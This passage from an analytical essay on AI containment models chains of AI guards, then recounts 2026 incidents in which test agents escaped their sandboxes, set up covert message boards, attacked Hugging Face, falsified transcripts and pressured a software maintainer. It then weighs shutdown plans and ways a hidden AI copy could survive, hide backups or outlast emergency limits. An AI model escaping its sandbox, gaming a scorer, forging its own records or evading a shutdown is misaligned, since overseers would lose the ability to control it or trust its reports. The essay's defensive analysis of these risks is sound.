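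The estimates allow for a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. This resembles Carlsmith's hope that each generation of AI could help people control the next. Smaller gaps in capability make each step easier, but all of the steps have to succeed.

Suppose the game favors the Guard by 400 points when the two sides have equal general ability, and the final system is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. Each point of general ability is worth one point in the game to either side. The formula then gives these results:

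| Steps in the chain | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are much better than one, but the chain still fails two times out of three, even though the game favors the Guard. Without that advantage, adding steps would make things worse. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when neither side has a built-in advantage and both gain equally from general ability. A chain of AI guards therefore can't replace a container designed to favor the defender. The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, which they may not.

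The Elo formula also gives a rough way to think about *r*. A Guard that fails 1% of the time is about 800 points ahead. If a lead that large shrinks by 70 points in a generation, the AI becomes about 1.5 times as likely to get past the Guard, so *r* is about 1.5. For *r* to be 0.5, the Guard would have to extend its lead by about 120 points each generation. A container that works very well today could therefore eventually fail if its defenses improve even moderately more slowly than the systems inside it.

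Engels and colleagues also consider repeated trials, but with the same risk *p* every time, which is the case where *r* is 1. If *p* is 1%, people have about an even chance of still being in control after 69 trials. That many trials would take less than six years at one a month, or 69 years at one a year. Facing new systems less often would therefore give people more time even if their defenses never improved, as long as waiting did not make each system more dangerous.

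None of these figures is a forecast for a superintelligence. The models were much weaker than current ones, and the researchers instructed them to misbehave. Describing an escape to a model that is narrating a story is also very different from carrying one out. The players didn't learn from previous games, so the results mostly reflect the gap in general ability. A successor that had studied its guard could do much better than its rating suggests. KataGo's attackers were far worse at Go than KataGo, but they learned to beat it by practicing only against it.

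## What the escapes from test environments in 2026 show

The language models in Wargames tried to escape from a fictional company. In 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, by Anthropic and by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked real organizations over the internet, which the testers had not intended. None of these agents was close to superintelligent, but the incidents show what capable systems do when they reach the limits of their containment, and how much of what they learn remains after people stop them.

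### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. Each problem gives an agent a program with a specified flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve secret data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone, in sandboxes without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 problems that none of its models had ever solved, and some of these may have no solution.

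The agents rarely gave up. They found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared internal service, and 93% of the problems they discussed there came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

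The agents already had the answers to the test, although early accounts assumed that they were looking for them. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, they found a universal way of cheating in less than four hours. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

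OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers for full marks. A false belief had spread through the message board as efficiently as discoveries did.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the message board, and they let the test continue |
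| July 5–6 | After an outage, OpenAI blocks the known routes and rebuilds the service, which erases the board |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| July 19–20 | An alert about an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems leads the company to connect its agents with the attack |
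| July 21 | OpenAI makes its role public |

People had several chances to stop this earlier. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the message board meant, although another team had seen agents using it weeks before. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, still not knowing that its own agents were the attackers.

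People were only partly responsible for stopping the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents shut down at the same moment, including all the main organizers. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI ended the tests on July 19 and 20, after agents had gained full control of one of the company's research clusters.

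OpenAI then locked away the research model, stopped training models derived from it, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also adding independent barriers around its tests, and is training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

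OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but this incident is probably an easy test. The company used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behavior, and the next incident may look different.

### What the outside investigators could not see

During their six days at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had access to about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI chose the period they examined, which ended on July 13, so their review did not cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behavior arose in training, or how the company planned to fix it. They could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that nothing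 important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

The amount of material was a more basic problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their agents had lied, but were not confident that they would have caught a lie.

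The agents had also learned to falsify transcripts of what they had done, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The ones investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would be harder to find.

People who expect to stay ahead of AI count complete logs among the defenders' main advantages. In the 2026 escapes, the logs were too long for people to read and partly unreliable, even though Wijk and colleagues found that the agents nearly always wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators. The defenders still learned a great deal, but an AI that expected people to study its defeat could leave them much less evidence.

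### What remained after an agent stopped

The message board preserved findings that would otherwise have been lost when an agent was shut down, because each agent had its own sandbox. The agent that started the main board had decided that its problem was impossible. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same problem and a much larger computing budget, and the first agent gave it a file of notes. The second agent later organized the work of hundreds of others.

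Resetting an agent did not solve the problem either. A reset returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but the agent and everyone else could still read anything it had posted. Babcock and colleagues wanted containers to rule out this kind of carryover.

Some agents ended their own runs, or took risks that would probably ruin them, so that the others could learn from what happened. Recruiter agents looked for volunteers with little budget left, and sometimes pressured them heavily. A container that relies on shutting down misbehaving agents would do badly against a group like this, because each shutdown would give the remaining agents more information about how the container works.

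OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and erased the message board, but by July 8 agents had found other routes and built a new board. They could not have read the old messages. But OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board existed, and in rare cases that training had rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels. The rate of serious unauthorized communication rose sharply during one of the model's training runs. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the agents more likely to think of a message board later.

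If so, erasing the board's record did not remove the habit, which was by then part of the model. Or the agents may simply have had the same idea again. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had set up a smaller one five hours earlier. That fits this second explanation but doesn't settle the matter, since both groups had been through similar training. Either way, the repair lasted about two days. It was limited, and the people who made it had not grasped the problem, so its failure is weak evidence about how well a thorough repair would work.

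The incident also included something close to a successor learning from its predecessor. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in a shared area and used it to regain administrator access to the internal service. This is weaker evidence than a successor getting past a deliberate cleanup, because people had not yet found or removed the material. But it does mean that deleting or locking away a model is not enough if the next one can still reach its files.

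### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Six of them involved break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

This is a good example of people at one company learning from another company's defeat. Anthropic identified all three incidents within two days of starting to look. But about three months had passed before anyone looked, and in that time an AI could have used what it had taken.

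Claude had not broken out of anything. The instructions for each test said that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. Three models were involved, and they behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real, and did not stop.
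- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the harmful software it published.
- An unreleased research model, the newest, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though it had already broken in.

Anthropic considers this pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

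At the end of July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models for reasoning their way to convenient conclusions and for being willing to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. Closing the internet connection would not have corrected either fault. Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It has also asked its outside testers to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default.

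Anthropic has also signed an initial eight-week agreement for METR to investigate the July incidents independently. The agreement allows METR to look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which OpenAI's terms did not provide for.

### A better score from a model that suspects a test

On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. AISI stopped the agents within an hour of the alert, far faster than OpenAI had. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

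AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the safety filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it thought the scenario was fictional.

Researchers could investigate this by replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target is real and unconnected to the test. If the model attacked just as often, a mistaken belief that nothing was real would be less likely to explain the whole incident, unless the model disbelieved the researchers.

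If a newer model attacked less often in such a replay, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might be safer or just better at recognizing a test.

The overall attack rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose an older model never suspects a test and attacks in 20% of runs. A newer model suspects a test in 75% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 20% of the others. Its overall rate is only 5%, yet it is as likely as the older model to attack when it thinks the situation is real. Researchers could limit the comparison to runs in which the model doesn't mention a test, but a model can suspect one without writing it down.

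Replaying a famous incident also becomes less informative over time. A later model's training text may include accounts of the Mythos 5 case, so the model may recognize the scenario. To learn how a successor would behave, people will need new situations that its training text could not have described.

### Whether records of misbehavior change later models

Models that train on text about misbehaving AI can behave worse themselves, as the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment found with small models. In some tests, Anthropic's Claude threatened to blackmail people, and Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company attributes this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. Anthropic says that newer models no longer do it. The company gave this explanation after the event, so it is weaker evidence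 than an experiment that changes only the training text.

The rewards a model gets in training matter at least as much as the text it reads. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although the researchers had not trained it to do any of these things.

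In 2026 Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. So a model can develop the tendencies behind the Hugging Face attack without reading anything about that attack.

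Neither these experiments nor any others have tested whether a model given a detailed account of a failed escape escapes more often than an otherwise identical model without it. That possibility matters most for a successor. There is now plenty of material for such a test. METR and Redwood published 91 pages on the incident, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face's own account includes lines of code.

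Secrecy would have drawbacks too. If OpenAI had said nothing in July, Anthropic might not have looked for its own break-ins. A reasonable compromise would be to publish what went wrong in general terms, share the technical details only with other defenders, and keep both out of training data. But once a detailed report is on the public internet, no developer can be sure that others will leave it out of their training data.

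### Repairable faults or a trend

These incidents can be read as ordinary security failures. OpenAI's agents shared a poorly protected service, nobody was monitoring their reasoning, and staff who saw warning signs did not act on them. Anthropic's tests had an open internet connection that should have been closed. People know how to correct all of these faults.

Impossible tasks were also common in these cases. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been given one, and some of Claude's break-ins began when it could not reach its intended target. AISI describes a separate case where a setup mistake made a test unsolvable, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Checking beforehand that a task can be solved, and rewarding models for saying when it can't, should prevent some of this behavior.

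The reduced safeguards also made a large difference. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ordinary customers. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a released product would behave this way. They are more relevant to containment during a developer's own testing, since developers have to test a dangerous model without its safeguards to learn what it can do.

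However, when agents share what they find, making each agent a hundred times safer reduces the chance of an incident by less than a hundredfold. Suppose a test uses 20,000 agents, and each has one chance in 1,000 of starting a message board that the others will join. A board is then practically certain. If each agent's chance falls to one in 100,000, the chance of a board is still 18% in one test and 86% over ten such tests. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why either safety per agent has to improve faster than the number of agents grows, or people have to keep agents from communicating at all.

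Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that other researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as saying that the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. In late August she expected that within six months the best agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She also thought these agents could recruit later, more capable models and try to make them loyal to the group.

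Cotra's "halfway" is an impression, since nobody knows the full distance. The agents had no plan to take over anything, and they hindered each other. Some refused to take part, and a few interfered with the attack. But OpenAI's data support part of her concern. Serious unauthorized communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both increased during training, because some of this behavior earned rewards. A company that strengthens its sandboxes without changing those rewards would be training models to probe the sandboxes harder.

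Many people inside the companies are worried too. Nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic, signed a letter in July asking the US government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said after the investigation that no laboratory has a robust solution, and hoped that a slowdown would give people time to find one before building much more capable systems. Platformer also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who worries that AI systems coordinate better and move much faster than people. People inside the companies can see unreleased systems, but outsiders can't check what they report.

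The faults in these tests look repairable. The evidence for a trend is stronger for the models themselves, because training that rewards persistence on hard tasks will keep producing agents that look for ways around obstacles. It is still unknown whether broader repairs can keep up with these agents. The summer's repairs are only a few months old, and people have mostly tested them against incidents they already understood.

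Many of those repairs also depend on models writing down what they are doing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, and often noted that their actions were out of bounds. A superintelligence that wanted to escape would have strong reason to avoid writing down its plans. In May 2026 AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could weaken as AI advances. In December the institute reported signs that models were becoming harder to monitor.

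## Could a system that has spread be stopped, and kept stopped?

Monitoring gives people a chance to stop an AI system before it leaves its developer's machines. If they miss that chance, they have to stop it on other people's machines, perhaps in dozens of countries. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more time into safeguards (The Korea Times, *AI industry debate*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out before the summer's break-ins, found only early signs of the abilities that a loss of control would require.

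Nobody has yet had to stop an AI that spread around the world, so the evidence consists of plans, engineering estimates and exercises. Gruetzemacher's plan is a useful starting point because it covers the period after a successful first shutdown, when a hidden copy could return.

### What a spread system depends on

An escaped AI still runs on physical equipment. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure it would need, roughly from least to most harmful to shut down: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. An AI would need all five to operate worldwide, but it could survive in one region with only some of them. For example, a single data center with its own generators could keep a copy running for as long as the fuel lasted.

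People depend on most of the same infrastructure. A network that carries an AI's messages also carries hospital records and food orders, and if officials can't tell which machines the AI is using, they may have to shut down a great many that it isn't. Gruetzemacher sorts the possible responses into three classes by how much they disrupt:

| Class | Against an adversary | After an accident | Likely cost |
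|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, up to a whole data center | Automatic off switches, and points where a person has to approve the next step | Mostly local, though malware that the AI has already released may do wider damage |
| 1 | Cutting networks and denying the AI computing power, with several countries acting together | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, and splitting up national networks | Severe economic damage, and supply chains that could fail if outages last for days |
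| 2 | Shutting down power and industrial production | Shutdowns across many countries at once | Disrupted medical care, food and water for billions of people |

By this standard the escapes of 2026 were Class 0 incidents, because people could end them without shutting down anything the public relied on. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI that has spread beyond one data center is probably in more than two or three, so officials may have few options between closing one building and disrupting a country's networks. Class 1 measures also work only if the AI depends on equipment that the authorities can reach, and an AI that had moved onto home computers might not.

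He suggests using each class of response once the incident is about as damaging as the response would be. That is sensible when an AI is causing visible harm, but a patient one might cause very little until it was ready to win. Officials would then have to weigh a certain disaster against a possible one. Suppose a Class 2 shutdown would kill 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, the shutdown is worth doing if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than one percentage point. If officials think there is a 20% chance that the AI is about to kill everyone, the shutdown needs more than a 5% chance of preventing that. If stored food and backup power reduced the deaths to 8 million, anything above a 0.5% chance would be enough. Preparing for a shutdown would therefore make it easier to justify one early, when it is most likely to work.

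### Why an adversary calls for a different response

Some losses of control would be accidents. Many AI systems might react to each other faster than people can follow, and drain a power grid or a financial market without any of them intending to. People can end the trouble by disconnecting the systems from each other. For this, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions that people set up in advance and can quickly reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading during a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings pass a safe limit. Governments and companies could install similar mechanisms for AI now, with fairly little political opposition. If a breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

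An adversary adapts to the response. It could learn the level that trips the breaker and stay just below it, set off false alarms until people switched the breaker off, or wait for the reset. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials to escalate deliberately against an adversary, with each step needing approval at a higher level. He also wants them to keep every measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

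Deliberate escalation is slow, and an AI may act faster than officials can meet. The one exception he allows is an automatic shutdown with a very high threshold, which might be appropriate if an AI has crippled people's ability to respond at all. A false alarm that triggered it could itself be a catastrophe.

The plan doesn't cover how to detect an incident or how to tell an accident from an attack, which Gruetzemacher acknowledges as a limitation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face show how hard it could be to tell the two apart. They were trying to get a better test score and had no plan to take power, yet they found new routes when OpenAI closed the old ones. A system's goal may matter less for choosing a response than whether the system works around attempts to stop it.

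Gruetzemacher also classifies adversaries by how capable they are and how deeply they are embedded in infrastructure. A weak system with little presence is a nuisance. Weak systems swarming across many devices are hard to remove because of their number. A highly capable system that has only just escaped is dangerous but still depends on a few machines that people can identify, so for a short period they could stop it fairly easily. The worst case is a highly capable system that has backups in many places. A successor that knew how its predecessor had been caught early would have good reason to shorten that period, for instance by preparing its backups before it did anything noticeable.

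### Removing what remains

If people restore the power and the networks after a successful shutdown without removing the AI, they return to roughly the position they were in before. The players in the Washington game were left with this problem. In some ways people would be worse off, because they would have used up supplies and public patience, and the AI could find out how the shutdown had worked.

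After an accident, neutralizing the systems may only require disabling whatever let them coordinate, but an adversary may have prepared to survive this. In Gruetzemacher's main example, an AI hides parts of itself on many household devices before the shutdown. A simple program watches for news that governments are lifting their restrictions, then restarts the AI with instructions it wrote for itself beforehand. The restarted AI knows that its first attempt failed and has some idea why.

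The AI would need to make these preparations before anyone cut it off, which would take long-term planning and access to a great many devices. Storage is probably the easiest part. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a single home computer can hold. Running the model is harder, and Gruetzemacher accepts that the computation and the delays might both be excessive. If the work for each word had to pass through 100 devices in turn, with a delay of a twentieth of a second at each, a 1,000-word plan would take about 83 minutes. An AI that slow could not respond quickly to people's actions, but it might only need to run long enough to reach better hardware.

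Hidden parts also get lost when people wipe, replace or throw away their devices. The AI would therefore need spares, and each spare is another file that somebody could find. If the AI has split itself up, people can stop it by destroying every copy of any one part that it can't do without. Complete copies are harder to deal with because the AI survives if searchers miss even one. If there are 1,000 complete copies, and searchers have an independent 99.9% chance of finding each one, they have only about a 37% chance of finding them all.

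Unlike a newly built successor, a returning copy would be no more capable than when it lost, unless it found enough computing power to train further. People could have improved their defenses in the meantime. The copy would also know only as much about its defeat as it could read. It would learn very little while the networks were down, but it could catch up quickly once they were back, particularly if investigators had published a full account.

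People could make such a return much harder by reconnecting systems slowly. Gruetzemacher recommends that systems restart in a "safe mode" for checks before they return to normal use. Governments could also restore one region at a time and look for computing that nobody can explain. They could leave the largest data centers until last, because a revived copy would probably try to reach them. They might also stage a false reopening to see whether any hidden copy became active. A cautious copy could wait through all of this, so people could become more confident that nothing was left but never certain.

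Alternatively, governments could leave some restrictions in place permanently. They could turn the power back on but keep the networks disconnected, including those that link household devices, so that parts of an AI on different devices could not reach each other. Or people could replace all the network and computing equipment, which Gruetzemacher thinks would make them almost completely confident that the AI was gone. He doubts that anyone would do this unless the disaster had come close to ending humanity. The AI would probably stay silent, and people would be strongly tempted to reconnect the old networks. Replacement would also be difficult, because people would have to design and make the new chips without relying on the old machines, and avoid copying the AI across with their files.

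It may not be obvious what people have to remove. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that an AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that sets the model to work and gives it a memory. If somebody shuts off the model, the harness can connect to another company's model and carry on. Nguyen's conclusion that a model without its harness can't be rogue seems too strong, because during training OpenAI's models became more inclined to communicate without permission, and a new harness would not undo that. A thorough cleanup would have to deal with both the model and the harness.

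### Three last resorts

If shutting down particular sites failed, a government might look for a measure that worked everywhere at once. Vermeer (2025) assessed three such measures for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considered only measures that might have global reach and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. He didn't expect any of them to be reliable.

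The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. The extent of the damage is very uncertain, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and nobody can measure the full effect without detonating a warhead. Each pulse would be strong over only a limited area, so covering even a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 detonations. Other nuclear powers could mistake them for an attack and retaliate. The pulses might also harm people more than the AI, since people would lose much of their electricity, while the AI might have shielded robots or backups. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

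Shutting down the internet would make it harder for an AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies. But engineers built the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and it has few central points to switch off. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and private links run by large companies. A government would need many organizations in other countries to act at the same moment. Some methods would mainly disrupt services built for human convenience, which a capable AI might not need. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, and organize the search without the internet.

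The third measure is to fight the AI with specialized AI. One kind of program would spread through computers and use up the processing power the rogue system needs, and another would hunt the system down and delete it. Vermeer considers these somewhat more promising than the other two measures, but they don't exist yet. A hunter restricted enough to stay under control may lose to an unrestricted opponent, and a less restricted one may become a second rogue AI. This is a practical version of Carlsmith's worry that only a superintelligence could stop a superintelligence. The hunter would have one important advantage, because people could give it whole data centers while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power.

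Gruetzemacher would use such programs mainly for neutralization, since they can't cut an AI off from power or networks as quickly as a shutdown can. That seems the better use for them, because a hunter sent in after a shutdown would face an AI that had already lost most of its computing power, so it might not need to be as capable or as free to act.

Vermeer thinks combining measures would constrain an AI more than any single measure, but might still not be enough. He concludes that governments need to plan together beforehand and, above all, prevent such a crisis. His pessimism is about stopping an AI that has already spread. He deliberately left local measures out of his analysis, and said in an interview for *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping an AI in a single building could be "trivially easy", because somebody could cut the power.

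### What officials could not find out in an exercise

RAND has also examined how people might make decisions in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from the spring of 2025. In each two-hour run, players acted as senior US officials advising the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials or staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The last run was the only one in which every player came from government.

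At the start of the game, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attack was carried out by uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread around the world and begun taking control of factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

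In the first half, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to move against possible Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

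The players wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but they didn't know which machines those were, whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with the companies that owned them, or what harm a shutdown would do. In two of the runs, players disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous, since that could also wreck equipment people needed for the recovery. Their ideas for striking back at the AI ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Smith and colleagues report that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

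That last judgment is weak evidence about real AI, because RAND wrote a scenario in which the agents had already spread. The unanswered questions are more informative. Most are about American infrastructure and companies, and the government could answer them before any crisis. The players also identified some steps they would take no matter who was responsible, including strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical systems, isolating data centers that an attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

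The exercise also exposed a weakness that a successor could use. If officials need to know who attacked them before they can choose a response, an AI could gain time by making its attack look like the work of a rival government.

### Preparing before anything escapes

The players wanted a detailed response plan, communications that an AI could not have compromised, and backups for systems such as finance, food and health care. They also wanted a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. The two governments would have to set up this channel beforehand. AI companies are holding their own exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, citing Axios, describes scenarios in which a rogue AI damages banks, telecommunications or power and water supplies.

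A plan also needs a rule for when to use it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control, that developers practice their procedures regularly, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with its researchers, describes a possible scale with five levels. The important line is between the third level, where people can still reverse what is happening, and the fourth, where they may be losing that ability. At the fourth level the AI may be hiding what it does, so officials could easily miss the change and would be safer treating the third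 level as the emergency.

Somebody also has to be willing to use the switch. Vermeer points out in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that shutting down a data center interrupts service for every customer and exposes the operator to complaints and lawsuits. If the operator isn't liable for damage it fails to prevent, using the switch may not be in its interest. Government officials don't have this conflict of interest, but Vermeer expects them to be worse than operators at recognizing when a shutdown is needed and at acting quickly.

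Two bills in the US Congress divide this responsibility differently. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, which came just before the bill was introduced, began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, while the main part of the Hugging Face attack took the agents about three days.

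The other bill, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would leave companies in control of the kill switch. Kennedy tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. His concern about scope is fair, but a cost threshold like the House bill's, which starts at $100 million of training compute, would largely address it.

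Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* argues that lawmakers should limit these powers in advance and let governors use them against AI only with objective, verifiable findings. In 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Such limits protect people from their governments, but they conflict with keeping restrictions in place until an AI is gone. A hidden copy could learn the time limit and wait for the restrictions to expire. Extensions reduce this problem, but a legislature would find it hard to keep approving them when nobody had seen the AI for months.

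Gruetzemacher emphasizes resilience most. He wants governments to prepare food, medicine and power supplies for a long shutdown, and to design their defenses to stop an AI attacker, since defenses that stop human attackers may not be enough. He also wants developers to install their own circuit breakers and report worrying behavior. He thinks that without much more regulation, nobody but the developers is likely to stop a hostile AI while the incident is still in Class 0.

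### Whether a successor could plan around published measures

Most of these plans are public. A successor could learn from them which systems governments intend to cut off and why RAND doubts the last resorts would work. It could prepare for a network shutdown, disguise its attack, or wait to return until the restrictions expire.

Publication weakens some measures much more than others. An AI that knows the exact reading that trips a circuit breaker can avoid it without extra resources, but to prepare its own electricity supply for a shutdown, it would need equipment that people might notice. Governments could therefore disclose that they have certain measures but keep the triggers, the locations and the names of the people in charge secret.

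They also have a reason to publish something, because a measure can't deter an AI that doesn't know about it. Gruetzemacher's argument that resilience deters an AI also applies to containment plans, but only if the threat to use them is credible. An AI that read that a shutdown would kill 80 million people might reasonably bet that no president would order one. That bet would look much worse if the AI read that the country had stored months of food and rehearsed the shutdown. Food stores and other preparations that seem to have little to do with AI could therefore influence a successor that had already found a way around the technical measures.

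Deterrence works only on an AI that has something to lose. An AI that expected people to replace it soon might take large risks, as Gruetzemacher notes. But it would also be more likely to attack before it was ready, when people would have a better chance of stopping it.
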